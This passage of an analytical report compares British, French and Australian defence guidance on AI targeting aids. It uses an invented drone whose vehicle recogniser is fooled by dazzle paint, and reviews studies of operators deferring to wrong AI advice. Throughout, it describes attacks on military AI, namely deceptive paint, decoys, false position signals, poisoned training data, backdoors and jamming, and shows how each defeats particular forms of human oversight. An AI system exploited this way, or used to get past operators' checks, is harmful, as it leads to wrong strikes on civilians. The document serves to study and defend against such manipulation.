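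The commander had full authority and a human assessment that was correct but uncertain, and still made the wrong choice. Gaetjens and colleagues asked what training or extra information would have helped. More explanation from the AI might have helped, because a commander who knew it had been trained only on toys, and not on children, would have had a reason to doubt it.

Allied IMPACT already required human approval for the use of weapons. A software tool took the operator through nine steps, including authorisation from command. In the 2018 exercise, the tool failed to update during an engagement, and operators sometimes couldn't tell which of several engagements it was showing. These were faults in a research system, not attacks, but they show that a person can complete an approval procedure without clearly understanding what they are approving. An enemy could exploit that by corrupting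 the display.

### A proposed threshold for human authorisation

The case study's most useful proposal for a binding link is in its advice to Defence on accountability, where Gaetjens and colleagues suggested a matrix that assigns a level of risk to each type of decision. Human authorisation might be necessary above a certain level, while the AI could make low-risk decisions by itself.

A robustness finding could fit naturally into this scheme. Suppose the AI is allowed to choose which vehicle inspects a building because a bad choice usually wastes only a few minutes. If a test showed that false position signals could make it send every vehicle to the wrong side of a city, the risk would rise, and once it crossed the threshold, an operator would have to approve each choice. Gaetjens and colleagues didn't make this connection, and the scheme would work this way only if someone updated the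 risk levels after attack tests.

They also asked whether people should authorise decisions once an AI had made a certain number by itself. There is a good mathematical reason to consider this. If each of 100 decisions has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

An enemy makes the problem worse, because one false signal could affect all 100 decisions at once. A limit based on ordinary failure rates would therefore be too loose for a system under attack.

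### Athena AI

The other application involved a real product, Athena AI, a targeting aid from an Australian company. It identifies people and objects that an operator must not attack, including civilians, people who are injured or surrendering, and buildings with protected symbols. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), an article that shares its main title with the workshop report, describes Athena AI's development.

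The team began with scenarios from a former military legal officer and held workshops with lawyers, philosophers and human factors specialists. This work produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months, considering the neural network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. The team also discussed the ethics of its data, including what would happen if the system mislabelled something.

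Unlike Gaetjens and colleagues, the Athena team used the ethical risk matrix. The team recorded who would deal with each risk and by when, and reviewed the entries periodically and at every project milestone. It could close a risk, mark it as reduced or keep monitoring it. This is how the matrix should be used, but Roberson and colleagues did not publish the entries, so outsiders can't tell whether they covered false red crosses or other forms of deception.

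The team can use robustness findings to update the rules for using the system at each six-monthly review. For example, if performance had fallen because an enemy was disguising trucks as ambulances, the team could revise its advice on when operators should check the AI's labels. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, so six months would be slow in a war, and a review after each important finding would be safer.

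The team can trace each neural network to its training data, its results on unseen footage, and any requirements it had to pass. Operators can see the AI's confidence levels and should learn when to cross-check them. Human decision-makers remain legally and ethically responsible throughout. The article doesn't give the pass requirements or any error rates, and it doesn't report a test against an enemy. Results on unseen footage are weak evidence of how a network handles deception if nobody in that footage was trying to deceive the camera.

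Athena AI also may not provide independent support for the *Method*. The project started in 2018, and some of its procedures became tools in the *Method*. One of the article's writers was from the company, and two had also written the workshop report. They described a thoughtful design process and said that later testing would provide a more robust review. The article shows that a company could use the tools, but it does not measure whether they made the product harder to manipulate.

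### Australia's nine-stage system of control

Australia had described human control over weapons more systematically before the *Method* appeared. In 2019 it presented a paper on its "system of control" at talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. The paper divided legal, policy, technical and professional controls into nine stages of a weapon's life. Devitt and colleagues reproduced the stage titles in the governance facet. The table's right-hand column illustrates how a finding about dazzle paint could matter at each stage, and is not part of the Australian paper.

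| Stage | How the finding could matter |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Rules could require attack tests |
| 2. Design and development | Engineers could add a thermal sensor |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers could measure how often paint fools the recogniser |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | Operators could practise on footage of painted trucks |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | A commander could choose a different weapon |
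| 6. Weapon use parameters | Limits could exclude roads that civilians share |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Crews could train on the enemy's latest patterns |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Commanders could require closer approval of attacks |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Analysts could look for missed or mistaken targets |

Seven of the nine stages concern decisions that people make before they use a weapon. This suits fast weapons, which may leave no time for human approval, and gives people several chances to respond to a bad test result. It also spreads responsibility widely, so testers at stage three could discover a weakness while the people who set limits at stage six worked from an older report. The stage titles don't show whether the testers must report a finding to the people who set limits, or whether anyone must then tighten a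 limit.

People working at later stages also have to pass new information back to earlier ones. If analysts at stage nine learn that an enemy has changed its paint, testers at stage three need to try the new pattern before crews train on it at stage seven. To ensure this, a rule could require a new test, and temporary limits on use, whenever a unit reports a successful deception.

The paper's diplomatic status limits what it can require. Gaetjens and colleagues described it as a "non-paper", an informal document that lets a country present ideas without committing itself to a particular agenda. It describes controls that Australia says it already applies, some of which, such as the Article 36 review of new weapons, have their own legal force. Roberson and colleagues noted that these reviews usually come late in a weapon's purchase, when there is little chance to improve the design. They wanted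 the reviews to begin during early development, when a weakness to deception would also be cheaper to fix.

### Policy after the *Method*

The Department of Defence presented the *Method* as a starting point when it announced the release. An air force leader quoted in the announcement expected projects such as Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies with crewed ones, to apply the tools. The department also promised further work on ethical frameworks for AI, but it set no deadline and did not commit to making any framework binding.

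The two applications suggest that the main rules were still missing some time later. Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence develop policies on accountability, training and data, but acknowledged that they had not had time to check whether it already had any. Roberson and colleagues argued in 2022 that wider use of such methods would require mandates for ethical design and assurance, for instance in acquisition and testing. They had set up a community of practice to encourage this.

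None of these publications identifies a binding Australian policy on military AI comparable to JSP 936, and they are too old to show whether Defence has adopted one by 2026. If it has, adding a column for attack test results to the *Method*'s risk matrix and a related requirement to the LEAPP would matter most against adversarial manipulation. The LEAPP would require a change to the operator's role, or limits on the system's use, when those results fall below a threshold set by Defence.

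## One deceived targeting aid under all three countries' guidance

An invented case makes the documents easier to compare. Engineers fit the vehicle recogniser from earlier examples to a drone that searches roads and proposes targets to an operator, who approves or rejects each one. Before the drone enters service, a test team finds that the recogniser identifies 95% of ordinary army trucks but only 20% of those in dazzle paint. When the team paints buses in the same pattern, the recogniser proposes 5% of them as army trucks. The operator will therefore receive no proposal for most painted trucks and will occasionally have to recognise and reject a painted bus.

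### The finding in the UK

Under paragraph 81 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive, the team must report any remaining known weakness to the risk owner. Under paragraph 165, relevant information must accompany a model, but the ministry only recommends including known weaknesses, so the recogniser's next user may not learn about the paint.

When the drone passes from its developers to the unit that will fly it, paragraph 102 requires a second person, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer, to understand and accept the risk of using it. Paragraph 104 provides for an earlier warning if the project is "medium or high risk", but the directive's ratings, which run from Minor to Critical, include neither term.

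The team may have to repeat the trial first. If it tested the recogniser on a different system, paragraph 175 requires the team to analyse and mitigate the differences between that system and the drone. Height alone could change the result, as it did in simulations by Shrestha and colleagues.

The risk owner then judges whether the evidence justifies how much operators will rely on the recogniser. If the risk is Major or higher, paragraph 28 recommends recording why the project chose AI over existing technology, here an operator searching the footage unaided. Senior leaders must review the ethical risks and keep evidence of their decisions (paragraph 87), so an investigator could later find out who knew about the buses.

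The risk owner could order retraining, keep the drone away from roads that buses use, or have the operator watch all the footage. The risk owner may also be able to change nothing, because paragraph 207 accepts that some systems can tolerate incorrect outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. The risk owner could argue that the operator will reject the buses, and that finding one painted truck in five is better than finding none.

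That argument is reasonable if the drone only has to find some trucks to attack, but dangerous if a convoy commander treats an absence of proposals as evidence that the road ahead is clear. The second use relies more on the recogniser, so the risk owner would find it harder to defend doing nothing, but JSP 936 doesn't require a change in the operator's role in either case. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement gives the duty holder a separate reason to refuse the drone if the available control doesn't match the risk, but it provides no way to measure whether it does.

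### The finding in France

In France, this drone falls under the 2025 opinion of the Comité d'éthique de la défense, *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. The committee's 2021 opinion does not cover the drone because it leaves out decision aids.

The 2025 opinion doesn't name anyone to receive the finding. Recommendation 9 calls for formal chains of responsibility for command, control and execution. A ministry that followed it would know who is responsible for the drone, but testers would still have no stated duty to report to that person.

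It is clearer about who decides. Under paragraph 46, those in charge decide on deployment and use, and under paragraph 55, only people assess a risk and choose whether to accept it. An official who followed this advice could not let a software-generated risk score determine whether the drone enters service. Paragraph 44 also stresses the importance of legal review from start to finish when AI performs functions such as identification, so lawyers should be told about the buses.

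These officials could respond in almost any way, including by leaving the operator's job unchanged. Principle 8 makes human decisions depend on the context, including whether the environment is hostile, and leaves the assessment to the command. An enemy who paints trucks plainly makes the environment hostile, but the principle doesn't call for closer supervision there. Paragraph 67 supports an operator who disagrees with the recogniser, which helps when the recogniser wrongly proposes a bus but not when it fails to propose a truck.

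The committee's 2022 opinion on digital tools might force a decision before the drone entered service, but only if paint counted as a security flaw.

### The finding in Australia

In Australia, the project team would probably enter the finding in the ethical risk matrix that Devitt and colleagues proposed. The team might rate the risk "High", name an engineer to retrain the recogniser by December, and list extra work for the operator as a second action. This record would be useful, but the drone could enter service with both actions half complete.

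On a larger programme, the contractor's assurance plan would also have to describe how the operator and the software divide the work, but the contractor wouldn't have to change that division.

Gaetjens and colleagues suggested that a person might have to authorise any decision above a certain level of risk. The drone would already meet that requirement, however easily paint fooled it, because the operator authorises every strike.

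### If the drone may fire without approval

In this version, the drone attacks whatever the recogniser identifies as an army truck, without needing human approval. It could therefore attack a painted bus that an operator might have rejected.

The drone fits the British directive's description of an autonomous system (paragraph 32), because it can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The team must assess the effects on people at this new level of autonomy. Because the team can no longer count the operator's rejection of buses as a safeguard, the residual risk should rise and the decision may go to someone more senior. People must still have meaningful control, but no paragraph automatically restores the operator's veto, and the ministry could try to achieve that control by limiting where and when the drone operates.

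In France, the drone now comes under the 2021 opinion. It is a SALIA if it stays within the framework set by its commander and has the required safeguards. Guideline G17 calls for mechanisms that guarantee human control over its use, including emergency deactivation where appropriate.

The committee also considered the American Phalanx, a ship-defence system that detects, classifies and engages targets by itself once in operation. If such a weapon destroyed an aircraft that wasn't hostile, the committee would want to know who chose to deploy it there, whether anyone knew an error was possible, and whether its designers had documented the risk. For the drone, the test report would largely answer the last two questions. It would make it easier to establish responsibility after the drone hit a bus, but nobody would have been required to act on the report beforehand.

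In paragraph 85, the committee suggested that people may find lethal force by a SALIA more acceptable when it responds to an attack on soldiers or civilians. That could affect when a commander allows the drone to fire, but it doesn't affect whether the recogniser can tell a bus from a truck.

The Australian material contains the clearest objection to this version. Devitt and colleagues wrote that full autonomy needs very high robustness, which nobody had yet achieved. A figure of 20% is far below that. The threshold suggested by Gaetjens and colleagues would also require human authorisation if Defence rated lethal strikes as high risk. But these sources are a workshop report and a case study, and the armed forces are free to ignore both.

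### If the weakness appears during a war

Here the drone is already in service when enemy trucks appear in a new paint scheme. Paragraph 6 of JSP 936 covers such fast-changing situations. Risk owners must understand the uncertainty and communicate the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. The operator must therefore be told about the paint, which is the firmest duty towards operators in any of the documents. The operator may then look more carefully, but nobody has to give them new powers or tasks.

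Under paragraph 194, risk management must also be able to keep pace with changes in AI development and use. A three-month review would be hard to justify if the enemy repainted its trucks every few weeks.

Deciding whether to ground the drone is harder. The directive requires people to withdraw a system that is behaving outside acceptable bounds, but it also allows trade-offs between ethical risk and operational effectiveness. A commander who expects to lose soldiers without the drone will argue for a trade-off. The directive doesn't settle what counts as acceptable, so the commander and those who want to ground the drone must argue about it when they have the least opportunity to do so.

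French operators should notice that the recogniser is failing and take over. Under principle 9, they should also report their decision to a higher authority, so other units could learn about the paint. But this response depends on someone noticing trucks that the drone never proposed as targets. Recommendation 6 would let a commander reduce the automation if the designers had built in a setting for it.

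The Australian tools offer the least help, because teams use them to plan and manage projects. A project officer could add the new paint to the matrix, but the tools contain no procedure for changing an operator's orders in the field.

### If retraining raises the result to 70%

Engineers retrain the recogniser on pictures of painted vehicles, and it now identifies 70% of painted trucks. If the enemy paints four trucks in five, overall accuracy rises from 35% to 75%. But the new version is more tolerant of odd-looking vehicles and proposes 12 in every 100 painted buses as targets, up from five.

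The British team must test old and new abilities, and paragraph 122 requires it to involve users in testing after retraining. Operators would therefore have a chance to notice the extra buses before the new version entered service.

A result of 70% would fail a performance target of 80% but pass one of 60%. Paragraph 77 also allows targets that are "globally at least equivalent" to existing ones, so a team replacing human observers might accept 70% if the observers had to meet the same standard. None of these targets would expose the problem with buses unless the team had also set a separate limit on false proposals.

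The French committee regarded the ability to retrain as crucial and advised teams to consider repeating their checks. An Australian project could mark the risk as reduced. But if a commander had given the operator extra tasks after the first trial, none of the documents would settle whether 70% was enough to remove them.

### The five questions answered

The table gives the answers to the five questions for each document as a whole. "Yes" means the text calls for the step, even if the text is only advice. Numbers in brackets are paragraph numbers, and other entries name the passage or guideline.

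| Document | Names an enemy acting on the AI? | Requires tests against that enemy? | Sets a pass mark? | Clear who receives the finding and what they must do? | Requires a change in human control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, 2022 strategy | Yes (threats to British AI) | No (suppliers "may need to consider" interference) | No (testing passages) | Partly (suppliers disclose limitations) | No (fallback modes have no trigger) |
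| Ministry of Defence, 2022 policy statement | Partly (reliability: security only) | No (reliability: tests of limits, no enemy) | No (reliability: "acceptable" limits) | Partly (responsibility: duty holders) | Partly (responsibility: control must match risk) |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Yes (197) | Partly (171, 209) | Partly (76: each team sets its own) | Yes (81, 87) | Partly (6, 58, 91) |
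| Comité d'éthique de la défense, 2021 opinion | Yes (94, 95) | No (140) | No (G13, G18) | Partly (G14) | Partly (G10: limits on use) |
| *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* | Yes (47, 49) | Partly (47, principle 7) | No (57: "robust enough") | No (70) | Partly (recommendation 7: if soldiers notice) |
| Devitt and colleagues, *Method* | Yes (misuse and risks) | Partly (test and evaluation: suggested) | No (test and evaluation) | Partly (risk matrix) | No (scope: full autonomy only) |

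The last column contains no "yes", and its four "partly" entries cover quite different situations. Under JSP 936, a bad result can lead to withdrawal, whereas the 2025 French opinion depends on a soldier noticing the problem during an operation.

### Why the documents differ

Much of the variation comes from the documents' different purposes. JSP 936 gives project teams instructions, so it needs named recipients, approval levels and a procedure for halting a system. Its wide scope helps explain why it leaves performance figures to each team.

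The French committee was advising political and military leaders. In paragraph 37 of its 2021 opinion, it explained that it had chosen to provide a method for analysing weapons rather than examine them case by case. A minister deciding which kinds of weapon France should develop needs a distinction like that between SALA and SALIA more than a score that a targeting aid must reach against dazzle paint.

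The Australian *Method* came out of research and, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2021), was meant to improve communication between software engineers, integrators and operators. Devitt and colleagues warned that adopting AI too late could put Australia at a military disadvantage, while adopting it too early could cause inadvertent harm. When the report came out, iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* reported that projects "could soon be subject" to the checklist, so it was then a proposal.

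Purpose doesn't fully explain why neither document has a rule on manipulation, since either could have included one without changing its character. The French committee was strict elsewhere, insisting that the command approve any new framework for a SALIA however urgent the situation, and JSP 936 already contains a duty to withdraw misbehaving systems.

### Judgement or fixed rules

The UK Ministry of Defence gives the best argument for leaving the human role to judgement. Its cover note to JSP 936 declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. Paragraph 50 adds that teams must almost always balance the ethical principles against one another, and that a good result will look different for each use. Missing 80% of painted trucks, for example, is disappointing when the drone is searching for targets,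 but could be fatal to a convoy that relies on it for warning.

Attacks also change, so a rule about black and white stripes would be useless against the next pattern, while a rule covering every conceivable pattern might keep useful systems out of service. The right human role can change just as quickly. An operator may easily confirm every target with one drone but be unable to do so with 20. The French committee expected its advice to age, and guideline G1 calls for periodic updates as technology and doctrine develop.

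The case against relying on judgement is that people can accept a finding on paper and change nothing. In all three countries, the drone in the original example could enter service with the same operator, screen and instructions as before the trial. The British file would be the most complete, with a report, a rating and a signed decision, but none of these would help the operator find the missing trucks. The decision-makers may also be under pressure to deliver the drone on time.

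The French committee recognised a similar danger. Under Principle P5, the line between SALA and SALIA can't depend only on people using a weapon properly, and must also rest on technical or organisational guarantees. Paragraph 55 explains that letting a weapon exceed its specification might occasionally bring an operational advantage, and that a commander might then accept it. A commander could be similarly tempted to use a drone that is easy to deceive but badly needed, which is a good reason to decide how to respond before the fighting starts.

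*From AI ethics principles to practices* proposes a middle course, which it illustrates with the UK ministry's principles. An independent ethics board drawn from several interested groups would turn the principles into specific requirements for each stage of an AI system's life. It would also set criteria for balancing the principles according to the system's purpose and context. For the drone, the board could decide before the trial that missed trucks matter more in convoy protection than in a search for targets. This would take the decision away from the project team without imposing one standard on every system. But a board would probably be too slow to respond to each new paint scheme, so it would have to decide in advance what should happen when a system fails.

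The arguments for judgement are compatible with a rule that someone must choose each project's minimum and response before seeing the test results.

### A sentence that would create a binding link

One sentence could do this:

> If tests or operations show that an enemy can push a system below the minimum performance its approving authority set in advance, commanders must either switch off the affected function or use the system only with the stricter form of human control already shown to limit that failure. The restriction stays in place until the system meets the minimum in a repeat test.

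For the drone, the approving authority might require the recogniser to identify at least 80% of painted trucks and to propose no more than one in 100 painted buses. The authority would also choose a response to each kind of failure. If the recogniser missed too many trucks, a second crew member would search all the footage. If it proposed too many buses, the operator would have to confirm every target with a thermal sensor. The project would have to show in trials that both measures worked.

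In the original example, the recogniser fails on both counts, with 20% of trucks and five buses. The drone could enter service only with both measures in place. If the unit could not spare a second crew member, it would have to switch off the proposals and have the operator search the footage.

The version that fires without approval does not meet the limit on buses, so it would no longer be allowed to fire by itself. An operator would have to confirm each target with the thermal sensor before a strike.

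Retraining doesn't lift the restrictions either, because 70% is still below the 80% minimum and the number of buses has risen to 12. If the authority had set the minimum for trucks at 65%, the second crew member could stand down, but the thermal check would stay. Because the minimum affects which restrictions apply, the sentence has the approving authority set it, not the team that wants to pass. The rule would also need to separately require attack tests, since a team that never tried the pattern would have nothing to report before the drone entered service.

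The wartime example is the hardest. The word "operations" means that the rule applies as soon as a unit has evidence that the new paint works, even without a formal trial. But a commander under attack may have neither a spare crew member nor a tested alternative, and switching off the proposals could lead to deaths. In the earlier drone swarm example, even an automatic defence fooled by every decoy did better than an operator who approved every shot.

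A workable rule would probably need an exception for such cases. A named senior officer could suspend the rule for 48 hours, with written reasons. This would make the link less strict, but the suspension would expire unless the officer signed it again. JSP 936, by contrast, sets no expiry date on a risk owner's decision to accept a weakness.

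## Whether more human control protects against manipulation

A rule that gives people more control over a weak system assumes that they will catch its errors. The rule proposed for the deceived drone partly guards against that assumption being false, because it accepts only forms of human control that have worked in trials. Human control could easily fail such trials, because an operator can correct an error only with some way of telling that the machine is wrong, and a competent enemy will try to take that away.

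### What the operator can see

Operators are best placed to detect manipulation when they have independent information, such as the webcam pictures that contradicted the false ship tracks off Sevastopol. That information can come from the same sensor the system uses. A person watching the drone's video interprets the picture of the striped truck differently from the recogniser, and may know at once what it is.

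An operator who sees only the AI's output is much less able to detect manipulation. If the screen shows a map marker labelled "army truck" and no picture, the operator has reason to reject the label only if it is implausible, for example because the marker is in the middle of a lake.

An enemy can also deceive the person and the machine with the same object. Recognition software may classify a full-size wooden copy of a missile launcher as a real one, and the operator watching the video may make the same mistake. A second person watching the same video would add little protection.

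The table shows how much this could matter if an enemy caused 100 false identifications. The catch rates are invented.

| What the operator has | Example | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Clear video of a bus that the recogniser has labelled a truck | 85 | 15 |
| Only the AI's output | A map marker labelled "army truck" | 10 | 90 |
| A view that the same decoy deceives | Video of a wooden launcher | 5 | 95 |

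An operator's catch rate therefore applies to a particular attack and may not hold for another. Suppose a ministry finds that operators reject 85 of 100 painted buses, and so adds an operator to every drone. If the enemy then switches from paint to wooden launchers, equally careful operators let 95 of 100 errors through.

### Wrong advice that people could check

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the UK, France and Australia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

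People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the pattern suggests that a little familiarity with AI may make people rely on it more, so a short awareness course might do little to protect an operator.

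Future officers followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier images, where participants could check the advice against a visual guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for factors such as practice scores and background in AI.

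This is the most encouraging evidence for human control, because the task resembles that of an operator who can see a painted bus and reject the label "truck". But Kahn and colleagues' 8.3% includes only participants who switched to the wrong answer. It leaves out anyone who had already made the same mistake unaided, so it isn't the share of errors that would get through. The experiment also can't show that military training caused the difference, since the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways and took the survey three years later.

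In the survey, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the tests were relevant. But if a recogniser was tested only on images that nobody had manipulated, describing it as extensively tested would encourage operators to rely on a system that an enemy can easily fool.

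### Wrong advice that people could not check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied people who could no longer check the evidence for their decisions. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw a rapid series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, disagreeing with them half the time at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

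When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3% of cases in an online experiment with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is worse than guessing. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its manner made little difference, since people still reversed their identification in 65.1% of cases when a plain machine showed its verdicts in a text box.

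Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task doesn't model real military target identification, and recommend further studies with military personnel. Even so, their results are reason for caution about displays that give an operator a label without a usable picture. Participants who deferred to the machine had been less confident in their first answer than those who kept it. An enemy who obscures the scene, for instance with smoke, might therefore also make the operator more dependent on the deceived machine. More reassuringly, participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

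### Targets that the machine misses

The deceived drone's main weakness is that it doesn't propose most painted trucks as targets. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) studied such omissions with a simple search task in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. Online participants looked for a letter T among similar shapes, while a simulated machine-learning model drew a box around any shape it had supposedly identified as the T.

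Participants easily rejected false boxes when the model was often wrong, because they only had to look inside the box. They rejected significantly fewer when the model was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate. Missed targets were a bigger problem. When the model failed to mark a T, participants answered correctly less than 70% of the time on average, however accurate the model was overall. A separate group working without a model found about 74% of the targets, so the model seems to have made people worse at finding the targets it missed.

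If this carries over to the drone, an operator who searches the footage with the recogniser's boxes on the screen may find fewer painted trucks than an operator without a recogniser. A second crew member who has to search all the footage should probably do so without the boxes. Instructions may also help. In another experiment, Matzen and colleagues told some participants that correctly classifying images without a target mattered most, and this improved their performance when the model had missed a target.

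Real searches are harder than the experiment in at least one respect. A T appeared in 60% of the experiment's images, but operators looking for undersea threats may examine an entire set of sonar data without finding any, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025).

Switching the AI off may not restore an operator's judgement immediately. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI made no fewer errors once they worked without it. They may have learned to misclassify things as the AI did. A crew that falls back on manual search after an attack could also keep repeating the AI's errors.

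In the aircraft, drone and letter experiments, the researchers gave people wrong advice but did not disguise one object as another. The results show how far a machine can mislead people, but not how often a decoy that fools a recogniser also fools its operator. That rate will vary with the deception, so a trial with striped trucks would be weak evidence of how operators would cope with the natural-looking camouflage in *VFACamou*.

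### When there is no time to supervise

A saturating attack leaves no time for human review, so the French ethics committee accepted more automation during such attacks. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the British defence laboratory Dstl list other obstacles to live supervision. An enemy may block communications, or there may be more systems than people can watch. Boardman and McNeish conclude that control exercised in advance may sometimes be the only feasible kind, though their paper does not represent Ministry of Defence policy.

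A case study annexed to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a drone operator attacking enemy armoured vehicles despite electronic jamming. Her drone can finish an attack by itself, but its software can't tell friend from foe because both sides use similar equipment. She keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops. She turns it on for one target, and a teammate confirms that the enemy vehicles are still at a distance from friendly forces. The video link fails several hundred metres from the target, after which nobody can abort the attack.

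Almost all the protection comes from decisions the crew made before losing the link. The teammate can still see what happens through video from another drone, but can't change it. Boardman and McNeish list six dimensions of human control, including understanding the situation and being able to affect the system's behaviour. This crew can still understand the situation but can no longer affect the system, so a second sensor helps only while someone can act on what it shows.

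Limits set in advance can also contain the harm from a deception that nobody notices, whereas supervision helps only if the supervisor spots the problem. If a ship's defences may fire only five interceptors before a person reviews the situation, the ship can waste no more than five on decoys before the review. However, the limit could also stop the defences from firing at a sixth missile that arrives during the review.

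### When operators distrust the machine

Fawcett argued in Wavell Room that fear of manipulation can lead people to disregard a system that is working correctly. Past accidents show the dangers of both trust and distrust. Horowitz and Kahn cite two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected the correct identification of a civilian airliner by the ship's systems. None of these accidents involved an enemy deceiving a machine.

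General suspicion can make an operator reject many real targets. In an invented example, a recogniser makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. An operator who rejects 90% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the correct ones stops 45 errors and loses 95 real targets. After training that emphasises distrust, the operator rejects 96% of the wrong proposals and 30% of the correct ones. This stops three more errors, 48 in total, but loses another 190 real targets, 285 in total. A commander might accept that if the wrong proposals are buses full of civilians, but probably not if they are empty decoys.

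The West Point experiment suggests that resisting bad advice and accepting good advice are separate skills. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, but both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate, in roughly 45% of the easier trials with an AI adviser. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude, because people may keep an answer out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the AI.

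Operators can also distrust the wrong part of a system's work. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, reports that participants frequently questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality, though one called it "useful for intel". An operator with that attitude might ignore a machine's opinion on whether an attack is right but accept its identification of the target, which an enemy can manipulate with paint.

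A second sensor works better than general suspicion because it gives the operator a specific reason to accept or reject each proposal. If a thermal image shows a warm engine where the recogniser has marked a truck, the operator can approve the proposal with more confidence. The enemy may respond by putting heaters in its decoys, so this check also needs regular testing.

### Testing the human check

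Boardman and McNeish discuss "nominal human control", in which people are present mainly to satisfy a policy but have too little time, understanding or power to affect the outcome. This problem could arise under JSP 936 because those who rate risk can count supervision as a safeguard without testing how well it works under attack.

A NATO research group has drafted requirements that could help, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. One would require a system to give trained people "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act. Each project would replace the bracketed words with a measurable figure and test it, probably with users in live or simulated conditions. The European Defence Agency's working group also wants verification to include the operator. It suggests that people may be able to handle adversarial attacks that AI can't, and such tests could check this.

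For the drone, testers could add painted buses and trucks to hours of ordinary footage without warning the operators. They would count the false proposals that operators caught, the trucks they missed and the correct proposals they rejected. A convincing result would take a lot of footage. If operators really caught only 90% of false proposals, the chance of their catching 29 in a row would be

0.9^29 ≈ 4.7%.

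A run of 29 catches would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate is above 90%, provided the catches were independent and came from many operators. If only one proposal in 100 is false, testers would need about 2,900 proposals to include 29 false ones. They could save time by making false proposals more common, but the results of Matzen and colleagues suggest that this would make operators look more vigilant than they would be in service.

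### Which forms of control suit which attacks

The matches in this table are inferences from the evidence and examples above, and the experiments tested only some of them.

| Attack | Human control likely to help | Human control unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Paint that hides a truck from the recogniser | A person who searches all the footage without the AI's boxes | Approval of the AI's proposals |
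| A pattern that makes the recogniser label a bus as a truck | Approval by an operator with a clear view of the bus and time to look | Approval based on the label alone |
| A decoy that also fools people | A check with a different kind of sensor, or a cap on automatic shots | A second person watching the same video |
| False position signals | Comparison with a separate source, such as a camera | Approval based on the same tracks |
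| Poisoned training data | People who check the labels and who staged the scenes, before training | Monitoring of ordinary performance alone |
| Jamming of the operator's link | Limits on area, time and targets, set before launch | Live supervision over that link |
| A saturating attack with decoys | Automatic settings and firing limits that crews have tested beforehand | Approval of every shot |

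Having an operator approve each proposal is perhaps the most familiar form of human control over weapons, but it is the main defence against only one of these attacks. It works against the mislabelled bus because the operator can compare the proposal with a picture that contradicts it. A backdoor that escapes the checks on training data can cause either a false label or a missed target, so the best control during use depends on which one it causes.

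An enemy can also combine attacks so that one blocks the usual defence against another. If it jams the thermal sensor's link while deploying wooden decoy launchers, the operator has only video, on which the decoys are built to look real. Commanders would need to decide before the mission whether the drone should then hold fire, return, or attack only targets that another source has already confirmed.
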